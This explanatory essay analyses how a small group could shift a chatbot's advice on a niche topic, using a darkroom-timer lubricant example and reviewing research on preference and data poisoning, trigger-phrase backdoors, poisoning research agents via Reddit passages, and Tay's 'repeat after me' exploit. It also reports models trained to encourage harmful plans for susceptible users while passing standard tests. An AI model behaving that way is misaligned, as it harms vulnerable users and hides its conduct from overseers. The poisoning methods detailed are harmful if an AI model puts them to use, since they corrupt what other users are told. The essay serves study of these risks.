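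A larger group can also estimate its prospects better, so its absolute size matters as well as its share. The restorers' group is far too small to make a useful estimate. With one target input, two labels and a 5% risk of error, the bound subtracts about 0.13 for sampling error, while the group's share is only 0.00006. The guarantee becomes informative only above roughly 100,000 chats, or 1% of the data. On a platform ten times as large, the group would need about 0.5% of the data. Gauthier and colleagues therefore suggest that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. They also acknowledge that the inequality they use is loose for rare events. A group that can't predict its success may still succeed.

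Other work relaxes the assumption of a single, perfectly coordinated group. *Sync or Sink* (2025) repeats the résumé experiment with some members inserting the wrong character or putting the right one in the wrong place. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) studies several groups that each try to attach their own labels, which may overlap. In the timer example, only one of the two sides resembles a group, since the 400 on the other side have probably never heard of one another. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers companies that train with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can change a model. If the limit applies to each chat, the total limit for someone with 75 chats is still 75 times that for someone with one.

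### Number or share

The total number of chats, ten million here, doesn't affect the result because it cancels out in the theorem. ((1 − *α*)/*α*) × *ξ* simplifies to the number of other people's chats on the topic divided by the group's, here 400/600. If the developer added 90 million chats about cooking and football, the eight's share would fall to 0.0006%, but the model would still recommend grease. If 3,600 more people instead asked about timers and chose oil, the eight would lose by 600 ratings to 4,000.

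A fixed number of items is therefore enough if the amount of competing material stays the same, however much other data the developer collects. If that material grows with the dataset, the group has to add more items to maintain its share. Niche topics are closer to the first case, because collecting more data may add very little about them.

One theoretical result seems to contradict this. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds preference pairs to a dataset needs a number proportional to the dataset's original size. The two results are compatible if the added pairs must outweigh the opposing influence of the whole dataset. In the models that Yang and colleagues analyse, all comparisons affect one shared set of parameters, so ratings on other subjects can counteract the attacker's pairs.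 The worked example treats timers as completely separate from other subjects. Real language models are somewhere between these two cases, and we can't determine where from theory alone.

Yang and colleagues study attackers who reverse existing ratings, which takes fewer ratings than adding new ones. If all 1,000 timer ratings favoured oil, an attacker could give grease 60% of the ratings by reversing 600 of them, but would have to add 1,500 to get the same result. Reversing other people's ratings requires access to the developer's data, though, and the eight can only add their own.

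Even a group that supplies a large share of the data on its topic needs enough items to affect training. Suppose the reward model starts out as if it had already been trained on 100 ratings in favor of each lubricant. If 600 new ratings favor grease and 400 favor the other lubricant, the totals are 700 and 500, and the trained model recommends grease 97% of the time. If only six favor grease and four favor the other, grease still has a 60% share, but the totals are 106 and 104, and the trained model recommends it 55% of the time.

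Small numbers also leave more to chance. If the developer's random selection includes just ten of the timer chats, grease has a majority about 63% of the time, oil has one 17% of the time, and the rest are ties. A model with small errors across all its data could also miss the topic altogether. The bound from Gauthier and colleagues reflects this by comparing the classifier's imperfection directly with the group's share. An *ε* of 0.01% would cancel any guarantee for a group with 0.006% of the data, but would hardly change the result in the original theorem.

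### What works against a dominant group

Knowledge from related subjects may do the most to limit a small group's influence. Suppose the reward model has also seen 100,000 ratings that favour oil for clock springs, and each counts for a small fraction of a timer rating. The eight who favour grease lead by 200 timer ratings, so they lose their majority once that fraction exceeds 0.2%. At 1%, the clock ratings count as much as 1,000 timer ratings, and grease has almost no chance.

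The same connection can help the eight if clockmakers generally prefer grease. It can also fail if the model learns that timers are an exception, which is more likely when the word "darkroom" reliably separates the two subjects. Ben-Dov and colleagues add that common training methods favour simple patterns and can miss complex ones, which a group can exploit. If the case for oil depends on the alloy, the temperature and the age of the spring, while the eight always recommend grease, they might do better than expected for such a small group.

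Pretraining sets the starting odds, and the eight's ratings multiply the odds of grease by about 58 whatever the starting point. A model that starts out recommending grease 10% of the time ends up at 86%, one that starts at 1% reaches 37%, and one that starts at 0.1% reaches only 5%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model is confident, but how confident it has to be depends on the penalty *τ*. With a penalty of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the model that starts at 0.1% ends up at 77%. On a niche topic, a model trained on only a few repair leaflets may have little basis for confidence.

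Other reward signals can reduce the gap or reverse it. If user approval has a quarter of the weight it has in the example and no other signal distinguishes the lubricants, the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.10 and the model recommends grease 73% of the time. At a hundredth of the weight, it recommends grease 51% of the time. A correctness check could reverse the result if it drew on reliable information about timers. With approval at a quarter of its weight, a check that gave oil a 0.2 advantage would reduce grease recommendations to 27%.

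## Experiments with ratings

The worked example relies on the assumption that the eight restorers' ratings would carry over to a newcomer's question. Researchers have tested this assumption directly, though mostly on small models and with invented users.

### Planting a claim with a thumbs-up

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single ordinary user could teach a chatbot something false through ratings alone. A user can rate only what the model has already said, and the model won't produce a claim it has never encountered, but the user can include the claim in a message. If the message leads the model to repeat the claim in some replies and give an ordinary answer in others, the user can rate the first kind up and the second kind down.

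A sincere enthusiast can do much the same unintentionally. A restorer who asks whether graphite grease wouldn't be better than oil will get some replies that agree and some that don't, and will probably give a thumbs-up to the ones that agree.

The reason the model should produce the claim only some of the time lies in the training method. Hilel and colleagues mainly used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), one of the methods that accept single ratings. For each rated answer, it calculates

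loss = 1 − σ(*f* × *β* × (*r* − *z*))

and adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and *r* is the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become since tuning began. *z* measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have drifted overall, *β* sets the balance between following the ratings and staying close to the starting model, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After a thumbs-up, the loss falls as *r* rises. An answer that the model already gives every time can't become more probable, so praising it changes almost nothing. An answer that it gives half the time still has room to grow.

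The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection that stood in for ordinary users' ratings. The other 200 favoured a false claim, such as that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. The researchers then showed the model pairs of statements, one false and one ordinary, and counted how often it gave the false one the higher probability.

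Before training, it did so for 5% of the pairs. After training, it did so for 51%, or 65% if the planted messages also included a normal question about the animal. The figure reached 97% when the researchers wrote the planted answers themselves, as someone with access to the developer's data could. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only those scores would have seen nothing wrong.

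The ratings moved the model from rejecting the claim almost every time to picking it 51% of the time, which is about what guessing between two statements would produce. That is still a large change for 200 ratings, a third of what the restorers supplied in the worked example. But hardly anyone writes about wags, so the claim had very little to compete with.

### False news among ordinary ratings

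For a harder test, Hilel and colleagues invented four financial news stories about well-known subjects. In one, the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by 1.5 percentage points in an emergency meeting. They varied the number of planted and ordinary ratings and trained 240 models for each combination, 60 per story.

Without any planted ratings, the model preferred the false story 34% of the time, which Hilel and colleagues attribute to a small model's tendency to make things up. Adding 1,000 planted ratings to 2,000 ordinary ones raised the figure from 27% to 85%. The effect was only moderately weaker with five times as many ordinary ratings (10,000), where the same 1,000 planted ones raised the figure from 32% to 73%.

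This result fits the theory that the number of planted items matters more than their share of all the data, but it was an easy test. The ordinary ratings were about other subjects, like the millions of chats about cooking and football in the worked example. Zephyr had also already been trained on the collection they came from, so the researchers expected them to change little. The experiment had no equivalent of the 400 people who prefer oil, such as a thousand users rating true statements about the Federal Reserve. It therefore shows that unrelated ratings don't protect a subject, but it didn't test how well opposing ratings would.

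### Choosing a claim and writing it

All these figures come from questions with the answers supplied, but the newcomer asks an open question, so the chatbot has to come up with "graphite grease" itself.

In the 2026 revision of their study, Hilel and colleagues added open-ended questions and used GPT-4o to check the replies for the planted claim or traces of it. The invented facts mostly did not appear, reaching 16% of answers only when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were planted. For this test, the researchers also trained the models with smaller adjustments and three passes through the data, because the original settings risked ruining the models' output. The change in question format may therefore not explain the whole drop.

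A model can choose a claim in a multiple-choice question but hardly ever write it. Suppose that, when asked what a wag is, the model would originally write a certain sentence about a jungle animal once in a billion replies, and a certain sentence about a dog-walking app once in a million. If tuning makes the jungle sentence 10,000 times more probable, it becomes ten times as probable as the app sentence, so the model chooses it in the multiple-choice question. Yet the model would still write it only once in 100,000 replies. Other sentences about jungle animals would also become more probable, but they may start from very low odds too.

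The effects were small under a second training method, direct preference optimization (DPO). The models chose the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice questions and produced it in 5% of open-ended answers. The revised *LLM Hypnosis*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the effects in its abstract as persisting under both methods, which somewhat overstates the DPO results.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) reported a similar gap in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They trained two models with DPO on pairs of answers, 10% of them planted. In each planted pair, the preferred answer to a question about AI expressed an unrequested negative view of AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without it. After training, both models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 99% of the planted pairs, up from 7% or less. But when the models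 wrote their own answers to new questions about AI, the negative view appeared in only 30% of replies from the model with 2.8 billion weights and 7% from the model with 7 billion, up from 1% for both.

Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers. It can widen that difference without making the preferred answer likely. In their main experiments, models learned by copying planted examples instead of comparing pairs of answers, and the planted behaviour then appeared in at least 82% of new test cases. The tasks were different, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are some evidence that a written correction that the developer turns into an example answer could help the restorers more than a great many ratings.

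Results for open-ended answers aren't always weak. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports an attack on an image question-answering model with 2 billion weights. When 8% of the training pairs were planted, the model included the attacker's chosen answers in its free-form replies, and the effect lasted through five passes of training. These were specific answers that a program could find by matching words, so they may have been easier to teach than an attitude or a description of an imaginary animal.

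Hilel and colleagues also rated up code that switched off a security check when connecting to a website. When 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were planted, the model preferred the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 3% or less before. The habit carried over to open-ended requests much more readily than the invented facts about animals did.

One likely reason is that the insecure code differs from the safe code by a single setting. Any program for that task reaches the point where the setting could go, so a small change in the odds of including it is enough. To describe a wag as a jungle animal, the model has to answer differently from the first few words. The restorers' claim is more like the code example. Almost any answer about the mainspring will name a lubricant, and the model only has to write "graphite grease" instead of "light oil". If this explanation is right,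 ratings could affect advice about timers more than they affected descriptions of wags, though nobody has tested a claim like the restorers'.

Earlier experiments mostly changed how models write or which answers a reward model favours. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), reversed rankings made a model write longer answers. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), planted examples taught reward models to favour replies that mentioned a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a chosen tone. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes how someone who runs a training service could reverse the labels on one topic so that the reward model misjudges only answers about that topic. All three assume more control over the data than a chatbot user has.

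### Who rates what

Who rates which answers can also change a model, even if every rater is honest and does the same amount of work. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, used existing judgements of whether chatbot replies were safe. In one set-up, 104 people each rated three replies, and each reply had three raters. An organiser used people's earlier judgements to assign each reply to raters likely to call it unsafe. The researchers then trained a model on the ratings and used it to judge new replies.

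This raised the share of new replies that the model flagged as unsafe to 72.4%, compared with 15.6% when assignments ignored earlier judgements. With a different split of the same data, the share rose only from 0% to 5%, so the size of the effect depended heavily on which replies were in the training set.

The organiser has the power here, and the restorers have no say over who else rates. But chatbot users in effect assign themselves, because they rate answers to questions they chose to ask, and a per-user cap wouldn't change that.

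Such an effect can also arise unintentionally, because chance can matter a good deal when three people rate each item. Liu and colleagues also compared models trained on several assignments that made no use of past judgements. Pairs of these models disagreed on an average of 13% of decisions in one set-up, but only 0.2% in another.

Ratings from other models can pass on preferences in ways that human ratings probably can't. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a 7-billion-weight model write strings of numbers. A second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, rated the strings based on which ones became more probable under that instruction. Training the first copy on these ratings modestly increased its preference for the animal in a multiple-choice test, and reversing the ratings reduced that preference.

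*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related effect of choosing which preference pairs to keep. Training on the chosen pairs strengthened a trait such as sycophancy even though the pairs looked unrelated to it, and this also happened in four models unrelated to the one used to choose the pairs. The restorers couldn't do this by hand, since both techniques require calculating a model's probabilities. But a developer who reads through a set of ratings and finds nothing about lubricants still can't be sure that training on it will leave the model's other preferences unchanged.

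### Treating a minority differently

Williams and colleagues found that a small group's ratings don't always disappear into the average. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, on ratings that another language model generated for simulated users. After each round of training, they collected ratings of the latest version's replies and trained it again.

In one scenario, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Susceptible users rated the chatbot higher when it encouraged them, while the others preferred sound advice. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged those users and still gave the rest appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller percentages. The model used short descriptions of users' backgrounds to tell the two groups apart, and it could still do so when the descriptions didn't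 say that anyone was gullible.

An average over all users would have hidden this. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and in the 2% case the scores were no different from before training, because the tests contained nothing to set off the behaviour. They also tried to prevent it with extra safety training and by filtering the data, with only partial success.

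The model in this experiment responded to gullible users, but a topic could also serve as the cue. "Darkroom timer" is at least as easy for a model to recognise as a gullible person. A model could start recommending grease for darkroom timers while still recommending oil for clocks, sewing machines and bicycles, and general tests would probably miss that change too.

Williams and colleagues also found that a model that had learned to encourage one kind of harmful plan tended to encourage others, often in quite different scenarios. After the same training, the model's behaviour therefore differed sharply between kinds of users but much less between subjects. A plausible explanation is that the two kinds of users rated the same behaviour in opposite ways, while no ratings discouraged the model from carrying it into a new subject.

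If this holds for timers, the advice about grease would not spread to topics where other people's ratings contradict it. Ratings from clock owners who prefer oil, for example, would keep the model from recommending grease for clocks. But if nobody rates answers about clockwork kitchen timers, the model may start recommending grease for those too.

The same ability to separate users could also protect the newcomer. Unlike newcomers, the restorers probably use part numbers and trade terms, and they may describe the spring before asking about it. A model could learn to recommend grease to people who write like that and continue to recommend oil to everyone else. Ratings from the 400 outsiders would make this more likely, because they give the model examples of the same subject without the expert's way of writing. The chatbot would then recommend grease to the restorers from any account they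 tried, and they might conclude that they had changed its answer for everyone.

### Real users and larger models

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided how many were susceptible and how those users would react. Their results therefore show how such ratings affect a model in training, but not how often real people give them. They didn't test real users because it would have been expensive and, in these scenarios, ethically difficult. They argue that it is enough for a small minority of real people to sometimes reward bad answers. That is easy to believe about harmful advice, but it is harder to say how many people would consistently rate answers about a niche topic such as mainsprings.

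The planted ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* are even tidier, because they all support the same claim and include no mistaken clicks or changes of mind. Real restorers would disagree with one another, leave most replies unrated and sometimes rate a reply highly because it was friendly.

Another gap in the evidence is that results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. A 7-billion-weight model that prefers false financial news a third of the time before anyone has tampered with it has little knowledge to overcome. A larger model may have learned more about springs and start with stronger odds in favour of oil. But it may also learn from fewer examples and be better at treating one topic as an exception, so extra size could help or hurt the restorers. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour increase in models of up to 27 billion weights. Hilel and colleagues tested only the first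 step on the much larger GPT-5, checking whether it could be led to produce a planted claim but not training it on the resulting ratings.

The experiments also covered only two invented animals, four news stories and one coding flaw, all on a single model. A commercial developer may filter out such ratings before training.

Meta has run an experiment with real users and a larger model. Han and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion parameters using the heart reactions people had left on replies from the company's chatbot. They randomly assigned users to that model or to versions trained with less weight on the hearts or none, and each version received at least a million prompts. Users of the model with the most weight on hearts left 28% more of them than users of the version with none. With a third of that weight, the increase was 9.7%.

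The clearest change was a more cheerful tone. The model also began ending conversations with everyone too early, because the few people who leave hearts often do so when they say goodbye. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. In the version with the most weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes repeated the word turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

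This is good evidence that real reactions can affect other users' conversations, but the changes were in the model's manner, not in what it stated as fact, and they did not come from a small community. Hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, which are not niche topics.

The way Han and colleagues trained their reward model could still help the restorers. Only about one message in a thousand had a heart, so they raised the share of such messages to a tenth of the training examples. That multiplied the weight of a message with a heart, relative to one without, by about 110. If one habitual rater left most of the hearts on replies about timers, the weight of those replies would increase by the same factor.

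## Experiments with text written by small groups

A developer can also train on the text of the eight restorers' chats without using any ratings. In published experiments, changing a model took from a few hundred to many thousands of documents, depending on what the model was being taught and how much other text contradicted it.

### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in this text. In each document, ordinary prose turned into random gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. The researchers then added the phrase to 300 new passages and measured whether the models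 continued with gibberish.

A hundred documents were not enough for any model, but 250 were enough at every size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the amount of other text made little difference. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiment, the pattern held even after they raised the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

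These models learned a narrow response to a phrase. They wrote normally without it, and in the German experiment a similar-looking phrase mostly had no effect. A model that produces gibberish on cue hasn't learned a false claim that it could repeat to a newcomer or use in planning a repair. The experiments therefore don't show that 250 web pages about graphite grease would lead a model to adopt their claims.

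The planted documents also had no competition, because no other text showed what should follow the trigger phrase. The same was true of the unusual dash that Hardt and colleagues put into résumés, but the restorers have to compete with at least a few leaflets and forum threads.

The response may not last, either. More training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, and in a small test the planted responses didn't survive later fine-tuning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that three of their four planted effects survived fine-tuning, but they had poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as much text as the 250 documents. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the 250-document study, says it is still unclear whether the result holds for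 larger models or more complex behaviour.

Getting documents into the training data can be harder than writing them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13% of comments planted on web pages would reach a training corpus. At that rate, someone would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to expect 250 comments to reach the corpus. The estimate covers comments on other people's pages, so it can't be used to predict how much of a small group's own forum a developer would keep.

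### How often a model has to see a fact

Research on rare facts is closer to the restorers' case because it measures whether a model can recall a piece of information. An early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models, even one with 176 billion weights, answered more accurately when there were more such documents.

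If a model learned almost nothing from the few repair leaflets, the eight restorers have little to overcome. But their own writing is also rare, so the model may fail to learn from it too.

Later studies could count exposures more precisely. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models with 360 million weights that learned facts the researchers had invented, so nothing in the data contradicted them. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Counts based on real text are probably higher because a document can mention a timer and a tin of grease without saying that the grease belongs in the timer.

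There doesn't seem to be a sharp threshold for how often a fact must appear before a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks every mention of a person, place or thing in a model's training text, reports that models recalled frequent facts better but also learned some that appeared only one to ten times. These were real facts, and *LMEnt* didn't examine whether other documents contradicted them.

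The number of times a model must see a fact before it can recall it also depends on how the developer trains the model. To save money, a developer can store the numbers used in training with four bits each instead of 16. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) found that models trained this way needed to see a fact more often. Their prediction error was 0.32 nats higher when every fact counted equally, but only 0.04 nats higher when facts counted in proportion to how often they appeared. Developers usually track the second kind of average, which can stay almost the same even when error on a rare topic changes a lot. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) similarly argues that existing evaluation practices obscure how models perform on rare knowledge.

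### From recalling a claim to using it

A model trained on a planted claim might pick "graphite grease" in a quiz but still recommend oil when someone asks what to buy for a repair. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would use a planted claim in other tasks and defend it when challenged. They had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on those documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

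One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The researchers gave the trained model related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and checked which temperature it used. For most of the 24 claims they tested, the trained models applied the planted information and kept to it through four rounds of argument with another model.

This took much more text than the trigger phrase did. Models generally began to accept a claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 250 to 1,250 documents from each of the eight. The teenager who wrote much of Scots Wikipedia easily exceeded that number. For plausible claims, though, the researchers could repeat a smaller set of documents many times with little loss.

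Plausibility made a large difference. Models trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it in physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. The probability a model assigned to the false answer before training was a good predictor of how firmly it accepted the answer afterwards. "Use graphite grease" is ordinary workshop advice, so it should be one of the easier claims to teach.

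The documents were also more effective when they stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another. Attributing the claim to well-known experts and institutions made no noticeable difference, so eight unknown hobbyists who agree might influence a model as much as a manufacturer. Varying the documents helped the model apply the claim to new tasks, but not answer direct questions. The restorers' chats might have that variety if they cover repairs, shopping and arguments with other collectors.

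Slocum and colleagues also tried invented chats instead of documents. Training only on the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice, implanted the false claim less effectively. Training on both sides of the conversation worked as well as documents. The assistant in these chats stated the false claim confidently, whereas the restorers' claim may appear only in their own messages, which developers usually mask during training.

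Most of the information contradicting these claims came from the model's pretraining. None of the planted documents contained arguments for the truth. A few claims concerned minor news, such as a golfer's career decision, but others concerned cake temperatures and gravity, which are not niche topics.

### When true text competes

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, mixed true and false statements in the same training data. They continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on text about 52 facts, such as the capital of France. Each fact appeared in many styles, from forum posts to encyclopedia entries, and the researchers varied how often the text gave a wrong answer instead of the right one.

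| Share of the text that was false | Questions answered with the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or more | Over 55% |

Even when the false version was as common as the true one, models gave it less than a third of the time. They had already learned these facts in their original training, which probably favoured the true version. Specialised facts changed less than common ones, so we can't assume that a rarer fact is always easier to overwrite. All 52 facts were well established, and none was as obscure as the lubricant in a darkroom timer.

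A majority opinion also affects a model differently when the model learns from text than when it is tuned on preferences. In the worked example with ratings, 60% support for grease led the model to recommend it in 98% of its answers. A model trained only to predict text should give each answer about as often as it appears in the text, so if 60% of documents recommended grease, the model would recommend it about 60% of the time. A small majority would decide every reply only if the chatbot always chose the most likely answer.

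A calculation in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) implies that a group has more influence on a model when its members agree on one answer. Suppose half the documents recommend oil and the other half are divided equally among *N* other lubricants. A model that reproduces those frequencies recommends oil 50% of the time and each of the others 50%/*N* of the time, or 10% if there are five. If the other half all recommend graphite grease instead, the model recommends it as often as oil.

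The same study trained models on problems that appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. The models still tended to favour the correct answer, possibly because correct answers follow a common rule, while a model has to memorise each unrelated mistake. If clock springs generally need oil, the same tendency could lead a model to favour oil for timers. Nobody has tested this tendency on a question where no rule gives the answer.

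One experiment tested false text about medicine, a subject that also has a great deal of accurate text. The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team at NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular open collection of training text, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with about 2,000 false articles about vaccines. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, models trained on the altered data produced 4.8% more harmful content.

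Vaccines are not a niche topic, and The Pile includes articles from PubMed, a large database of medical research, so the false articles had strong competition. That may be why they had a far weaker effect than the documents in the trigger experiment, despite being eight times as numerous, although the two studies measured different things. The harm was hard to detect because the altered models scored normally on standard medical benchmarks.

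### Learning from users' corrections

The experiments described so far used documents or chats written for those experiments. Researchers have also trained models on real users' corrections, which are messier. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes a method that found more than 170,000 pieces of feedback in people's conversations with chatbots. Training on this feedback improved the models, and newer conversations tended to contain more of it.

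Such a method finds mostly criticism. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat before training a reward model on the collection. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer and 17% were negative, leaving only about 1% for praise. A restorer who objects whenever the chatbot suggests oil would therefore leave a clear record, while a clockmaker who is happy with the same answer would probably leave none.

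Some WildChat users' complaints were unjustified because the chatbot had correctly refused a sensitive request. Liu and colleagues compared WildChat with conversations from Chatbot Arena, whose visitors come to test models. The Arena conversations were shorter and included more odd or poorly defined tasks, so corrections there may be less useful to developers for learning what people need.

These studies show that a developer can turn complaints into training data that improves a model's answers in general. None of them followed a single claim on a rare topic or compared one group's corrections with another's.

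### Short passages and AI search

A model could use retrieval to give a newcomer the same advice without any training on the eight people's chats. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much a short passage on a site such as Reddit could affect AI research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a report with citations.

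The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. They chose topics on which people often rely on advice from other users, such as restaurants, dating apps and how to cancel a subscription. The agents' searches kept returning the same pages. For example, one video appeared in the results for 11 questions comparing products.

For each topic and system, the researchers chose the user-written page that came up most often and added about 13 words recommending something that didn't exist. Their program added the words to the search results before the agent received them, so the real page didn't change. In a second test, the agents got full Reddit threads, with about 130 words added at the end of up to three pages per topic.

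| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report named the invented item | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Report named it, when the agent had retrieved the page | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| The same, with full Reddit threads | 53% | 41% | 30% |

The study's abstract gives 38–51% as a share of all reports, but that range applies only to cases where the agent had retrieved the page. Across all reports, the figure was 22–37%. That is still a large effect for 13 words. In the full-thread test, the added text was less than 4% of what the agents retrieved.

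The invented items could be recommended alongside real ones without replacing them. When asked about Mexican restaurants near Austin, one agent recommended several real places and added the fictitious one to the list. But a question about which lubricant to use normally has one answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether grease would replace oil or merely appear beside it.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how 13 open models handle direct conflicts between sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. So if a dozen forum pages repeat the same advice about grease, a model might favor it over a museum's scan of the repair leaflet that contradicts it.

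An obscure topic can make retrieval harder or easier to influence. In the main experiment, the agents almost never retrieved the chosen page for questions about two kinds of supplement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other sources, such as health authorities' websites, dominated one of those topics. They later tried 460 questions about supplements for which there was little good evidence, and the agent recommended an invented compound in 10% of its reports. No comparable authority covers darkroom timers, so a search might return little besides the restorers' own forum.

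The researchers didn't try to influence commercial products, because that would have meant posting false text on the live web. They only checked which pages those products cited. User-written sites made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only three of the 748 from OpenAI's equivalent. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* applies the result to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search, which goes beyond this evidence.

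### How to tell retrieval from training

The most useful test is to ask the same question with web search on and off. A chatbot's answers vary, so an observer needs to ask many times, and from an account with no saved memories. If 45 of 50 answers recommend grease with search on and only five do with search off, most of the effect comes from retrieval. If 43 still do with search off, the model's weights are enough to produce the answer. Turning search off may also make a model more cautious in general, so it helps to ask about an ordinary clock for comparison.

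Comparing model versions also helps show whether a recommendation comes from training. A released version's weights don't change, so if it starts recommending grease a week after the restorers publish a new page, training can't be the reason. If, with search off, an older version recommends oil and its successor recommends grease, the difference probably comes from training. A page published after the developer finished collecting the successor's training data can't be the source of that difference.

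Citations are helpful but can mislead. An observer should check that the cited page recommends grease. Even if it does, the model might have given the same answer without it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a page can influence a report that doesn't cite it.

Unusual details are better evidence of where a chatbot's answer came from. In the Reddit experiment, reports named an invented item only when the agent had retrieved the altered page. The restorers' website might contain a similar marker by accident, such as a misspelled grease brand. If the misspelling appears in the chatbot's answers only when search is on, the chatbot almost certainly got it from the web. If it also appears with search off, the model must have learned it in training, either from the website or from chats that repeated it.

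Arguing with the chatbot may provide a weaker clue about whether a claim came from its training or from a search. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in a model's instructions, the model often abandoned it when challenged, but it mostly kept false claims it had learned through training. Text from a search may have the same effect as text in the instructions, but the researchers didn't test that. Chatbots also give in to users for other reasons, including sycophancy.

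None of these tests can separate the effects of pretraining on the restorers' website from those of later training on their chats. If a developer has published its training data, outsiders can search it for documents about timers, as LMEnt did for other subjects. For most commercial models, only the developer could search the training data.

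## Incidents in deployed models

Outsiders learn about odd behaviour in commercial models mainly from company statements and news reports. Four episodes between 2016 and 2026 resemble the restorers' case in different ways. Their causes are harder to establish than in an experiment because nobody controlled who contributed what.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager, on 23 March 2016. CNN (2016) described it as one central program that people could reach through Twitter and two messaging apps, and that learned new language from those conversations. In less than a day it was praising Hitler and wishing death on feminists. Microsoft suspended Tay's Twitter account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database.

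Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had found a vulnerability in its chatbot Tay. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever came next. CNN reported that other users tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements.

Repeating a sentence on request involves no learning. If one of the eight had told Tay to repeat "use graphite grease", Tay would have posted the advice under its own name, but it might still have told a newcomer who then asked about mainsprings to use oil. The trick did so much damage because Tay posted its replies publicly. In a private chat with ChatGPT, only the person who asked for the sentence would see it.

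Tay may also have learned some of its language from users. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". But the site added that this would make the experience more personal "for you", which could mean that Tay remembered each user separately. It would be better evidence of shared learning if hateful replies to people who had written nothing hateful became more common as the attack went on, but a few notorious tweets out of 96,000 aren't enough to establish that pattern.

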